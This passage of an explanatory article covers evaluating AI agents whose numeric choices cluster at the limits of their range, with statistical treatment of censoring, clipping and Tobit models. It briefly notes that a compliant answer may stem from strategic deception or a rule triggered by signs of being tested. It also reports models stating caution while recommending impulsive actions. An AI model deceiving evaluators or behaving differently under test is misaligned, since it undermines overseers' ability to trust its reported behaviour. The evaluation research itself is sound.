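# Evaluating AI agents whose choices cluster at the limits of their range

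## What a choice at the limit hides

Researchers who test AI agents often have them choose an amount, such as a sum to invest, a number of coins to share with another player, or the part of a budget to spend. (An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, or LLM, that takes actions in pursuit of a goal.) The amounts the task allows make up the agent's *action range*, and the lowest and highest are the *limits*. Any choice strictly between the limits is an *interior choice*. A *run* is one complete trial of an agent on one task. Researchers usually collect many runs of the same task because an LLM picks its words partly at random, so the same agent can choose different amounts in different runs.

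A *pile-up* occurs when a large share of the choices lies exactly on a limit. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in LLM agents. In its experiment, an agent repeatedly delegated work to one of two peers, so the count for either peer could run from 0 to 50. A standard algorithm for such problems, which keeps trying the less-tested option until it has good evidence against it, produced counts in a smooth hump around the best split. The counts for all three LLMs crowded near 0 or 50, even when the two peers were equally good. This pattern is looser than a true pile-up because each count sums many small decisions and the counts lay near the extremes rather than exactly on them. But it creates much the same problem for the evaluator. If half the runs end near 0 and half near 50, the average is about 25, a split that hardly any run produced.

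### Why a record of choices is not enough

A record of choices shows only what an agent did on a particular task. Someone deciding whether to give the agent real money wants to know what it will do with another budget, under other prices, or in a situation nobody tested. A *disposition*, a stable tendency to choose in a certain way across situations, would carry over to those cases. Caution and generosity are examples. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, prefer the word "propensity" and distinguish what a system tends to do from its capability, which is what it can do. Their battery covers 28 propensities, including risk aversion and altruism.

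The evidence so far suggests that knowing about dispositions helps somewhat in predicting behaviour. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether an LLM would get a test question right. One version used ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities. The other also used ratings of how far the question brought three dispositions into play, including risk aversion. On sets of questions that were not in the training data, the second version did better for 10 of 12 LLMs. The average gain was 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of successes above failures. On new questions from familiar sets, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance. The improvement was slight, but it came in unfamiliar situations, where one would hope for it. Because the classifier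 predicted only right and wrong answers, these results don't show how well a disposition predicts an amount of money.

Evaluators have to work from an agent's choices, because its descriptions of itself can be misleading. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman et al., 2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires into realistic requests for advice and compared LLMs' self-reports with their recommendations. Models frequently endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive course. Evaluators also need choices from more than one situation, because near-identical answers to one scenario give little evidence about the next. The same study sampled 20 answers per scenario from each of 25 LLMs. Even where human judges split about evenly between two actions, over 91% of a model's answers, on average, favoured the same one.

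A regular pattern in a model's choices is not always a disposition. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) argue in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that a measured disposition describes a model only if it recurs when the items, framings or tasks change. They gave 56 LLMs a personality inventory whose items point in opposite directions. A worrier, for example, should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Models that gave high ratings to the first kind of item tended to give high ratings to the second kind too. A tendency to answer toward one end of the scale, whatever the item, accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number to every item. An evaluator who had asked only about worrying could have mistaken a habit of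 picking high numbers for strong and very consistent anxiety.

Even a real disposition may be hard to infer from behaviour. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that outputs under a sample of conditions do not identify the disposition that produced them. The same compliant answer can come from a stable representation of a value, a rule of thumb triggered by signs of a test, or strategic deception. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives mathematical bounds on how well behaviour alone can predict what an agent will do in a new environment, assuming an internal model of the world guides the agent.

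A choice at the limit can hide differences between agents. Below the maximum, a slightly bolder agent picks a slightly higher amount, and the evaluator can see the difference. At the upper limit, a bold agent and a much bolder one both pick the maximum, so the evaluator can't tell them apart. A statistics tutorial from UCLA gives a human example, an aptitude test scored from 200 to 800. Everyone who answers all the questions correctly receives 800, though they are probably not all equally able.

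### An agent with a budget

Suppose an agent must choose what share of a budget to spend, from 0 to 100%, and keeps the rest in reserve. In 37 of 100 runs, it chooses exactly 100%. In the other 63, it chooses shares strictly between 0 and 100%, which average 72%. What share is this agent disposed to spend?

One might answer 72, the average of the 63 runs in which the limit played no visible part. Averaging all the runs gives 82.36 (37 times 100 plus 63 times 72, divided by 100), though a plain average of bounded choices can mislead. One might also answer 100, since the agent spent that amount in more than a third of the runs. And there is a case for a figure above 82.36, because in some of the 37 runs at the limit the agent might have spent more if its budget had been larger.

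Which of these answers is right depends on what caused the 37 choices of 100, and the recorded number is the same whatever the cause.

### Censoring, truncation and corner solutions

*Censoring* occurs when the record shows the limit in place of any value beyond it, so a reader learns only the direction in which the true value lies. UCLA gives the example of American speedometers in the 1980s, when federal law capped their readings at 85 miles per hour, so a car going 110 showed the same reading as a car going 85. The budget agent's choices are censored if, in some runs, it would have spent 130% of the present budget had the money been available, but its choice was recorded as 100%.

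*Truncation* is a more thorough loss, because cases beyond a limit are missing from the data altogether. Think of a researcher who studies driving speeds from a file of speeding fines. Drivers who kept within the speed limit do not appear in the file at any speed, and the researcher cannot tell from it how many there were. If a faulty script deleted every run in which the budget agent chose 100, the evaluator would have 63 runs with an average of 72 and no sign that another 37 had taken place. With censoring the evaluator at least has the count of cases at the limit, and that count is valuable information. The distinction also has a practical side: regression models for truncated data, as UCLA warns, give inconsistent estimates on censored data, meaning that more cases need not bring them closer to the truth. (A regression is a fitted formula that relates an outcome to other quantities.)

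A *corner solution* is a limit that is the agent's best available choice given its goals and the payoffs. For example, the manual entry for *tobit*, a command in the statistics program Stata, analyses the working hours of 753 married women in 1975. Of these women, 43% did no paid work, and the rest averaged 1,303 hours a year. Zero is a limit because nobody can work fewer hours, and many of the women are at it. But a recorded zero is the true number of hours a woman worked for wages, not a measurement cut off at the limit. Likewise, if unspent money lapses at the end of the month and everything on offer is worth buying, 100 is the right share for the budget agent to spend and need not stand in for a larger figure.

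When a speedometer is stuck at its maximum of 85, the car still has a true speed. It's less obvious that an agent's choice of 100, the top of its range, also reflects some underlying value. An evaluator has to settle whether such a value exists before deciding what an estimate describes, though assuming that it does is enough for the mathematics.

### Tobin's households and the latent value

The supposed quantity is the *latent value*: the unobserved value that a model supposes the agent would have chosen without the limit. Write y* for the latent value and y for the recorded choice. For the budget agent, with limits at 0 and 100, censoring then works as follows:

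- if y* is 0 or less, y = 0;
- if y* lies between 0 and 100, y = y*;
- if y* is 100 or more, y = 100.

An interior choice gives the latent value exactly. A choice of 100 gives only a lower bound for it.

Economists got this way of handling pile-ups from James Tobin's 1958 article in *Econometrica*, which is where *Tobit at Fifty* (Enami and Mullahy, 2008) begins its history of the method. Tobin was studying household spending on durable goods. Many households buy none in a given year, and no household can spend less than zero. In a plot of spending against income, some points therefore rise with income while others lie in a row at zero, and a straight line fits the data badly.

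Amemiya (1982), in *Tobit Models*, reconstructs the reasoning with a simple economic model. A household divides its income between a durable good and everything else to get the most satisfaction. It must either pay at least the price of the cheapest version on sale or buy nothing. The amount it would ideally spend on the good without that constraint is y*. Amemiya assumes that y* is a linear function of income, plus a term for everything about the household that the researcher cannot observe. If y* is above the cheapest price, the household spends y*. Otherwise it spends nothing, and the researcher records a zero. Two households with zeros may have had quite different values of y*, one close to buying and the other far from it.

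Tobin assumed that y* follows a normal distribution and that the threshold is the same for every household. According to Amemiya, he fitted the model to survey data on 735 nonfarm households. He related the share of disposable income spent on durables to the age of the household head and the ratio of liquid assets to disposable income. The economist Arthur Goldberger later coined the name *Tobit model* because the model resembles probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes. The standard Tobit model is a regression for censored data that assumes normally distributed latent values. Biometricians and engineers developed similar methods more or less independently. The biometricians' methods were for patients who were still alive when last observed in a study.

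Econometricians now treat Tobin's original case as a corner solution, because a household that buys nothing really did spend zero. Stata's manual calls the latent variable in that case "an artificial construct".

### The normal distribution

Tobin's assumption about shape gives the method most of its power, and using it takes only a few facts about the normal distribution, the symmetric bell-shaped curve. Two numbers fix the curve. The *mean*, μ, is its centre. The *standard deviation*, σ, measures its spread: about 68% of values fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. To locate a value x on the curve, count how many standard deviations it lies above or below the mean:

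z = (x − μ) / σ

The *density* at x is the height of the curve there, which shows how thickly values cluster around x. It equals φ(z)/σ, where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2) / √(2π). The *cumulative probability*, Φ(z), is the chance of a value at or below x, so the chance of a value above x is 1 − Φ(z). Φ has no simple formula, but any statistics program will compute it.

If car speeds are normally distributed with a mean of 70 miles per hour and a standard deviation of 10, the old speedometer limit of 85 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Since Φ(1.5) is about 0.933, about 6.7% of the cars are going faster than 85, and all of their speedometers read 85. The density at 85 is about 0.013 per mile per hour, so roughly 1.3% of the cars are traveling within half a mile per hour of that speed.

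A continuous density gives any single exact value, such as 85.000…, a probability of zero. It therefore can't explain a cluster of observations on one point, as Amemiya notes of the households at zero. The Tobit model treats interior choices and choices at the limit differently. If the budget agent's latent values are normal, an interior choice y has the density φ((y − μ)/σ)/σ, while a choice of exactly 100 has the probability 1 − Φ((100 − μ)/σ), which is the area under the curve from 100 upward. Both μ and σ are unknown and must be estimated from the 100 runs.

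## Recognising a pile-up and finding its cause

The budget agent spent exactly 100% in 37 of its 100 runs. An evaluator should find out why before fitting a curve to those runs. A pile-up can come from the software around the agent, the payoffs, the agent's reasoning, a rule the agent follows in every situation, or a setting that a user chose. Some of these causes don't reflect the agent's disposition.

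### Logging, plotting and counting

The first step is to log both the value the agent proposed and the value the software carried out for every run, since unlogged values can't be recovered later. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, logged both for a simulated trading agent, along with how often the two differed and by how much.

An LLM agent gives its proposal as text, and a program called a parser has to find the number in it. Sometimes there is no usable number because the model refuses, explains at length without choosing, or names an amount outside the range. The way the software handles these answers can create a pile-up or conceal one. Some programs substitute a default choice, and if that default is zero, every unusable answer becomes a choice at the lower limit. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had LLMs play a repeated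 game. They treated a whole game as contaminated after a single such substitution, since one wrong move affects everything that follows. For each decision, they stored the raw answer, the extracted choice, the number of retries, the settings and the random seed.

Other programs discard the invalid answer and ask again. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, describe this as common practice and did it themselves, asking until they had 100 valid answers for each game. Of the 12 published experiments they reviewed, only four reported what share of the answers was invalid. Suppose the budget agent proposes 130 in 20 runs, and the software repeats the question each time until it gets a number no higher than 100. The evaluator ends up with 100 valid runs, but the data have been truncated, because the 20 proposals that showed most clearly how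 far the agent would have gone are missing. The evaluator could have avoided this by saving the rejected answers.

A histogram with narrow bars will usually show a pile-up at a glance. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) divided the actions of simulated robots into 11 bins, enough to show that the actions cluster toward the ends. But on a scale from −1 to 1, 11 equal bins put 0.85 and 1 in the same bar. To confirm that choices pile up at the limit itself, the evaluator should count those that equal it exactly and report that number beside the plot.

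It helps to count separately for each limit, model, prompt and round. If the budget agent's 100 runs were split evenly between two wordings of the same task, and all 37 runs that chose 100 used the same wording, the share at the limit would be 74% under that wording and zero under the other. The pooled figure of 37% would describe neither. Such differences are quite likely. When Wang and colleagues replaced an open question with a list of 21 amounts, the average choice changed significantly in 11 of 20 combinations of model and game. A pile-up already present in the first round of a game can't be a response to what the other players did, but one that grows from round to round might be.

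Counting each choice separately can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Ten choices at the limit in one game are weaker evidence than one such choice in each of ten games, because moves within a game depend on one another. Pham and colleagues therefore use the game, rather than the single decision, as their main unit of analysis.

### Clipping by the software

Clipping, which replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest limit, is the easiest cause to confirm. If the log shows that the agent proposed 130 and the executed value was 100, the software produced the 100.

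Wong and Campajola's trading agent shows how this happens. They trained it to act as a broker, which takes orders from clients and trades in the open market to offset the risk. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent picks a trading rate thousands of times in each simulated session. Each time, a neural network sets the centre of a normal distribution, and the software draws a rate from it. The distribution has no limits, but rates in the simulated market must lie between −100 and 100, so a draw of 120 becomes 100 before it affects the market.

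Clipping was rare. In one comparison, about 0.1% of the draws during training fell outside the range. In a later test with lower trading costs, the software clipped 0.029% of decisions. The study therefore illustrates the logging much better than it illustrates a pile-up.

It also contains a check that evaluators could borrow. The researchers chose a market for which mathematicians had already worked out the best strategy, so they could ask how often that strategy would need a rate beyond the limits. In the version of the market without random client orders, the ideal rate at step k is normally distributed with a known mean m and standard deviation s. The chance that it falls outside the range is the area in the two tails:

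Φ((−100 − m)/s) + 1 − Φ((100 − m)/s)

Adding up these chances over all the steps gives an upper bound of about 1 in 100,000 on the probability that the ideal strategy ever leaves the range. If the trained agent's choices had piled up at 100 in that market, the researchers would have known that the task didn't require it.

Clipped choices are the agent choices most like the stuck speedometer, because the agent proposed a value beyond the limit. If the log includes the original proposals, the evaluator can analyse them directly and may not need a model of censoring.

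Still, proposals beyond the limit can be hard to interpret. In the broker's market, a draw of 120 and a draw of 300 have the same effect, because the software turns both into 100. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer one over the other, and the distance beyond the limit may mean very little. If an LLM proposes 130% of a budget when the prompt stated the maximum, it may have misread the task or made an arithmetic mistake, in which case the figure is poor evidence of boldness.

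### Payoffs that favour an extreme

If the proposals and the executed values agree, the next thing to examine is the task, because the limit may be a corner solution.

In the 1950s and 1960s, control engineers proved that the fastest way to bring certain machines to a target is to push with full force one way and then with full force the other, which they called *bang-bang control*. Many practitioners later noticed that reinforcement learning agents that could apply any force between two limits often used little except the limits. Seyde and colleagues used the same theory to explain this behaviour.

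The explanation needs only one line of mathematics. Let the action a lie between −1 and 1. Let λ be the gain in future reward from one more unit of action at this moment, and let c(a) be the cost of the action itself. If the action affects the machine's motion in proportion to its size, the best choice is the a that makes λa − c(a) as large as possible. The result depends on the cost:

- With no cost, the expression is a straight line in a, and the highest point of a straight line is at one end. The best action is 1 if λ is positive and −1 if λ is negative.
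- With a cost equal to the size of the action, |a|, the best action is 0 as long as λ lies between −1 and 1. Outside that interval it is one of the limits.
- With a cost of a², the best action is λ/2 as long as λ lies between −2 and 2. Only a stronger incentive sends it to a limit.

For λ = 0.6, the best action is therefore 1 with no cost, 0 with the proportional cost and 0.3 with the squared cost. The same agent, with the same estimate of the action's value, would look reckless, idle or moderate depending on the cost term in the payoffs.

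Seyde and colleagues compared two kinds of agent, using four learning algorithms and eight simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk or balancing a pole on a cart. One kind could choose any force in the range, while the other could choose only the minimum or the maximum for each joint. The restricted agents generally did as well as the unrestricted ones. When the researchers plotted the unrestricted agents' actions, they found that these agents had mostly drifted to the extremes on their own.

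Agents might favour extreme actions only because they help with exploration during training. To test this, the researchers had new agents copy a fully trained, unrestricted one. On all but one task, copies limited to the extremes did about as well as copies that could use the whole range, which suggests that extreme actions were part of the solution itself. Penalising large actions made the extremes less common. On a pendulum swing-up task, a penalty based on the square of the action put the agent limited to extremes at a disadvantage, because it had to keep using full force after the pendulum was upright.

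An evaluator can check for this cause before running anything by calculating the payoff at several amounts across the range. If the payoff keeps rising all the way to the limit, a competent agent should choose the limit, much as one should choose the smallest bet when every bet loses on average. Choices at the limit then show that the agent can find the best option, but they are little evidence of whether it is cautious or bold, because both kinds of agent may have good reason to choose the limit.

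The calculation requires a goal. In the control tasks, the programmers specified it as a reward, but an LLM agent often receives only the rules.

### Reasoning to a corner

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave LLMs a game without telling them what to aim for. It was a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pool. Seven agents played for 15 rounds. In each round every agent received 20 tokens, chose how many to contribute, and kept the rest. The software multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally within the group. An agent that contributes c tokens therefore ends this stage with

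20 − c + 1.6 × (total contributions) / (number in the group)

In a group of seven, each token an agent puts in brings it back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens. An agent that cares about nothing but its own tokens in that round should contribute zero. Yet if everyone contributes everything, each ends with 32 tokens instead of 20. Zero is thus a corner solution for a selfish agent, and 20 is one for an agent that cares about the total. (At the start of each round the agents also chose between two groups, one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. The threat of punishment can make contributing worthwhile even for a selfish agent, so the arithmetic above is only part of the story.)

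The researchers compared ordinary LLMs with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. They called an agent a free rider when it gave 5 tokens or fewer and a high contributor when it gave 15 or more. These are the results for some of the models, with percentages rounded:

| Model | Mean contribution | Standard deviation | 5 or fewer | In between | 15 or more |
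|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 1.70 | 0% | 47% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 2.81 | 0% | 8% | 92% |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 8.19 | 69% | 7% | 24% |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 9.78 | 51% | 5% | 44% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.28 | 1.23 | 7% | 93% | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.07 | 1.00 | 0% | 89% | 11% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.57 | 8.58 | 30% | 5% | 66% |

On average, o1-preview and o3-mini with low reasoning contributed almost the same amount, 9.24 and 9.28 tokens, but o3-mini nearly always gave close to that amount and o1-preview hardly ever did. Their standard deviations show the difference. When choices must lie between 0 and 20, the standard deviation can't be much more than 10, and it gets that high only if half the choices are 0 and half are 20. The standard deviation for o1-preview was 9.78, so nearly all of its contributions were at or very near 0 or 20.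 This check is useful when published results give only a mean and a standard deviation.

The contrast between o1 and GPT-4o is weak evidence that reasoning causes extreme choices, because the two models differ in much besides reasoning. The three rows for o3-mini are better evidence, since there the researchers changed only how much the model reasoned. At the low and medium settings, about nine in ten contributions were in the middle of the range. At the high setting almost none were, but most contributions were large. More reasoning seems to have moved this model's choices away from the middle, but not consistently toward selfishness. This is one model family from early 2025 in one game, so I wouldn't rely on it heavily.

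This cause shows in the agent's written reasoning. The researchers asked each agent to justify its decision, and they associate the failures to cooperate with reasoning aimed at the agent's own payoff. A justification can mislead, like any description a model gives of itself, so changing the payoffs is a firmer test. If the multiplier rises from 1.6 to 8 in a group of seven, each token contributed returns more than one token to the contributor, and even a selfish agent that calculates its payoff should switch from giving 0 to giving 20. If the agent still gives nothing, it is doing something other than calculating its payoff.

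### A fixed policy

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. A fixed policy assigns the same action, or nearly the same, to situations that ought to get different ones.

Pham and colleagues looked for such rules in a simulated race between AI companies. In each round, two players choose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also pays more in every round, whatever the rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, but may suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings. The probability of a setback is proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. If it chose Unsafe in every round, the probability is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

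Each decision is a choice between two options, so the quantity with limits is the share of Unsafe choices, which runs from 0 to 100%. Over the first five rounds, 340 people chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average. The averages for seven LLMs, with 60 records each, ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

The models differed from people even more in variety. The researchers sorted the human records into four styles of play and assigned each model's records to the nearest style. The most cautious style accounted for 39% of the people and 99.2% of GPT-5-nano's records. The researchers also sorted people and models together, which produced eleven patterns. People appeared in all eleven, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two.

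Claude Opus 5 averaged 33%, but that moderate figure describes almost none of its behaviour, because it chose Unsafe in practically every decision when the maximum risk was low and in practically none when it was high. An evaluator who tested only one of these versions would have found it at one limit. This is arguably closer to a corner solution than to a fixed policy, because the change between versions was sensible given the payoffs. GPT-5-nano is a better example of a rule that hardly varies.

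The wording of the prompt can also determine which policy a model follows. In races with three to five players, the researchers gave each company's executive a persona, a sentence or so about that person's attitude to risk. When GPT-5.4-nano was in the lead, it chose Unsafe 3.3% of the time with a cautious persona and 99.3% with a risk-seeking one. Human players' risk preferences, measured with real stakes before the game, had almost no relation to how they played. The comparison is loose because a persona is an instruction and a measured preference isn't, but the results suggest that a model's pile-up may come from one sentence in the prompt.

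A model can also settle on a limit without following the game. When the researchers described the race in terms of technology, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, never chose Unsafe at any risk level. Under other stories with identical rules, it chose Unsafe up to a third of the time. In a separate test, the model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and got expected payoffs right 17% of the time. It would therefore be a mistake to interpret its avoidance of Unsafe under the technology story as caution. The researchers describe all these findings as exploratory and specific to the models and prompts they tested.

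Some cases fit more than one cause. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $100, and the other names the smallest share it would accept. If the offer is lower, both get nothing. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o named $1 in all 100 runs, as a selfish player would, since a dollar is better than nothing. But when the same model could divide $100 with no risk of refusal, it gave away $50 every time, though a selfish player would have kept it all. Together, the answers look more like two learned responses to two famous games than like one attitude to money.

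### A user's setting

In deployed systems, the amount may come from someone other than the agent. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of trading agents. Owners configured their agents with written instructions and five sliders, each running from 1 to 5. One fleet traded cryptocurrency with real money for 21 days in early 2026. The other has traded since June 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. The company that runs both fleets wrote the paper.

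An agent with five times *leverage* controls a position worth $500 for every $100 it puts up, so its gains and losses are five times as large. One would expect a careful trader to use less leverage when prices are volatile. The researchers divided 6,400 completed trades from the newer fleet into six equal groups by how much the price had varied in the previous 24 hours. The most volatile group was 5.7 times as volatile as the calmest, but the median leverage was 5.0 in every group.

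Leverage did vary with the agents' configuration. Each step up on the risk slider was associated with 0.425 more leverage, and where owners named a figure in their instructions, the agents' leverage followed it closely. Stable differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation. The model can't explain much of those differences, since 86 of the 91 agents active on one day in July ran on the same LLM.

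The report calls leverage "essentially a configuration constant", which seems a little strong. Moving the slider from its lowest to its highest position adds only about 1.7 to leverage, and 40% of the variation occurred within agents. Owners also chose their own slider settings, so those who picked a high setting may have written bolder instructions. The report doesn't show that 5.0 was the most leverage an agent could use, either. It is evidence that choices can cluster for reasons outside the model, and the same mechanism would produce a pile-up at a limit if the setting steered agents there.

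In 45% of the turns in which they opened a trade, agents wrote down how far the price would have to move to wipe out their position, but they still chose the same sizes. A calculation written beside a choice may not have produced it, so evaluators should be careful about using an agent's reasoning to explain why its choices cluster at a limit. The two fleets also handled conflicts between sliders and text in opposite ways. In the older fleet, a low setting on the trading activity slider held agents back even when the owner's text encouraged them to trade. In the newer fleet, agents routinely followed the text instead. An evaluator has to find out which input prevails in the system being tested, then change that input while keeping the rest the same.

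### Clusters away from the limits

None of this means that LLM agents are drawn to extremes in general. In some games, the extremes belong to the people.

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, had LLMs sell an item by auction. Before each auction, the seller sets a reserve price from 0 to 100, below which the item stays unsold. If it sells, the price is the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is higher. Forty agents from each of three models played 60 rounds, and the researchers compared them with 40 people who had played the same game. The people's reserve prices covered the whole range, with a standard deviation of 23. No model set a reserve price above 80, and the models' standard deviations were between 7.6 and 11.7. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random an LLM's word choices are, made no real difference.

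Breaking the results down by condition shows a pattern that isn't visible in the totals. With a single bidder, GPT-4o set an average reserve price of about 2, close to the lower limit. Because there is no second bid, the item sells at the reserve price, so a reserve of 2 earns 2. This looks more like a misunderstanding of the auction than caution.

A similar pattern appears in the bomb risk game, where a player decides how many of 100 boxes to open. Each box earns money, but the player loses everything if one of them contains the bomb. In tests by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B mostly opened exactly 50. Opening 50 gives the highest average winnings, so the models may have worked out the best choice. But DeepSeek also consistently contributed half its tokens in a public goods game, where half isn't the best choice for either a selfish player or the group. A habit of choosing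 half would explain both results.

Both games have a best choice inside the range, which may be why the models stayed there. The models were also older than the ones in the AI race. In both the auction and the race, the models varied little compared with people. A fixed policy can produce a narrow cluster in the middle as well as a pile-up at the limit, and the middle cluster is easier to overlook because the average looks reasonable.

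A pile-up may have several causes at once. The budget agent's user might have told it to spend freely, its task might reward spending, and software might reduce any proposal above 100 to 100. An evaluator can separate these causes by changing one at a time.

| Cause | Sign | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The software clips the proposal | The proposed value lies beyond the limit, and the executed value equals the limit | Analyse the proposals; if nobody stored them, treat choices at the limit as censored |
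| The payoffs favour an extreme | The calculated payoff rises all the way to the limit | Change the payoffs so that the best choice lies inside the range, and run the task again |
| The agent reasons its way to a corner | The written reasoning compares payoffs, and choices change with the amount of reasoning | Make a different choice serve the same goal, and see whether the agent switches |
| The agent follows a fixed policy | The choice stays the same across payoffs, rounds and opponents, or jumps when the wording changes | Test whether the agent understands the task, then vary the wording and the situation |
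| A user's setting fixes the value | Choices follow the setting and ignore the situation | Change the setting alone, and report results separately for each setting |

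## What goes wrong when bounded choices are averaged as they stand

Suppose the evaluator has traced the budget agent's 37 choices of 100 to clipping, and nobody stored the original proposals. Those choices are censored, but an ordinary average treats each of them as exactly 100. If the latent values follow a normal distribution, the evaluator can calculate the resulting error in the average.

The calculations below assume a latent mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 30 for this agent. Those two numbers reproduce its record, with 37% of the runs at the limit and an average of 72 in the rest. (A censored regression can work backwards from the record to the 90.)

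### The mean of a capped normal variable

Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the latent values, and let

a = (100 − μ) / σ

be the number of standard deviations from the latent mean up to the limit. A share 1 − Φ(a) of the runs ends at the limit, and each of these adds 100 to the total. The remaining share, Φ(a), keeps its latent values. Write such a value as μ + σz, with z below a. Summed over this part of the curve, the μ terms come to μ × Φ(a). The σz terms come to σ times the area under zφ(z) up to a, which is −φ(a), because the slope of the curve φ at z is −zφ(z). The sum is negative because the part of the bell curve that remains has more weight on the left. Putting the pieces together gives

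average choice = 100 × (1 − Φ(a)) + μ × Φ(a) − σ × φ(a)

For the budget agent, a is 10/30, or about 0.333, so Φ(a) is 0.631 and φ(a) is 0.377. The average is then 36.9 + 56.8 − 11.3 = 82.4. The formula leaves out the lower limit at 0, which is three standard deviations below the mean. Including it would add only about 0.01 to the average.

Differentiating the formula shows that when the latent mean rises by one point, the average rises by Φ(a), the share of runs below the limit. When the standard deviation rises by one point, the average falls by φ(a), even if the latent mean doesn't change. Most of the errors below come from one of these two effects.

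### The wrong level

The average of all runs, 82.4, is 7.6 points below the latent mean. Dropping the runs at the limit, which some evaluators prefer because those runs have incomplete information, increases the error to 18 points. It removes the highest latent values, so the average falls to 72.

Collecting more runs doesn't help. With 100 runs, the usual 95% confidence interval around the average is about 78 to 86, which already excludes 90. With 10,000 runs, it narrows to between 82.0 and 82.8. In *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, Šimkovic and Träuble (2019) simulated standard statistical methods and found that, in some cases, the conclusions became both more biased and more certain as more scores bunched near a limit.

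Clipping distorts the median less than the mean. If fewer than half of the runs are at the limit, the middle choice is an interior one, and clipping the values above it doesn't change it. The budget agent's recorded median should therefore be close to 90. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort*, a study of how mental abilities vary with age, shows the same thing with simulated test scores. Changing every score above 33 to 33 made the mean too low and the variance badly wrong, but changed the median much less. But once more than half of the runs are at the limit, the median is 100 and stays at 100 for every bolder agent.

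### Differences that shrink

A second agent with a latent mean of 130 and the same standard deviation of 30 has an a of −1, and the formula gives an average of 97.5. The two agents' latent means differ by 40 points, but their averages differ by 15.1. The table repeats the calculation for two more latent means, with a standard deviation of 30 throughout.

| Latent mean | Runs at 100 | Average choice | Standard deviation of choices |
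|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 37% | 82.4 | 20.8 |
| 110 | 63% | 92.4 | 14.1 |
| 130 | 84% | 97.5 | 7.8 |
| 150 | 95% | 99.4 | 3.6 |

The agent in each row is 20 points bolder than the one above it, but the averages rise by 10.0, then 5.1, then 1.9. With a few dozen runs per agent, an evaluator would have trouble telling the last two agents apart.

Šimkovic and Träuble describe a dispute among psychologists over this problem. In 2008 Schnall reported that people who had just seen words about cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. Other researchers repeated the study with the same materials and found no difference between the groups. Schnall replied that a ceiling had hidden the difference, since many people in both groups had given the harshest rating available. The ratings did cluster there, but several later analyses went against this explanation. In one, a Tobit model still showed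 no significant effect. In another, simulated ratings with a similar ceiling suggested that an ordinary test would have detected an effect of the original size 70–84% of the time.

So a pile-up shows that a limit could have hidden a difference, but showing that it did takes further work. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports one such check. Its experiments tested whether personalised AI-generated scenarios change people's attitudes to policy risks, and the attitude scores moved less than the other measures. The researchers refitted each attitude question with a Tobit model that treated answers at either end of the scale as censored, and found no evidence that the ceiling had suppressed the effects.

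### Interactions that aren't there

An evaluator often wants to know whether an instruction affects some agents more than others. Statisticians call such a difference an *interaction*. Suppose a line in the prompt, such as "the client wants results this quarter", adds 20 points to the latent mean of both agents. The first goes from 90 to 110 and the second from 130 to 150, but their average choices rise by 10.0 and 1.9 points.

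These averages make the instruction's effect look five times as strong for the cautious agent as for the bold one. An evaluator might be wrongly reassured that the bold agent resists pressure from its prompt. The bold agent had little room to show a response, because only 16% of its runs were below the limit to begin with.

If an instruction in the other direction lowered both latent means by 20 points, the averages would fall by about 15 and 5 points. Anyone comparing the two experiments would think that both agents respond more to calls for restraint than to calls for boldness, even though the latent shifts are equal in size.

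When an instruction moves two agents' averages in the same direction by different amounts, the limit may explain the interaction. If it raises one average and lowers the other while each agent's spread stays the same, the limit alone can't explain the interaction, because with an unchanged spread a higher latent mean always gives a higher average, however slightly.

Šimkovic and Träuble simulated two-factor experiments, the design one would use here. Bunching near the limits kept the standard analysis from detecting real main effects and interactions. The analysis also misidentified effects on several occasions regardless of how strong the bunching was, so the bunching didn't cause all of its mistakes.

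### Rankings that reverse

So far the agents have had the same spread. If their spreads differ, the agent with the higher latent mean can have the lower average choice.

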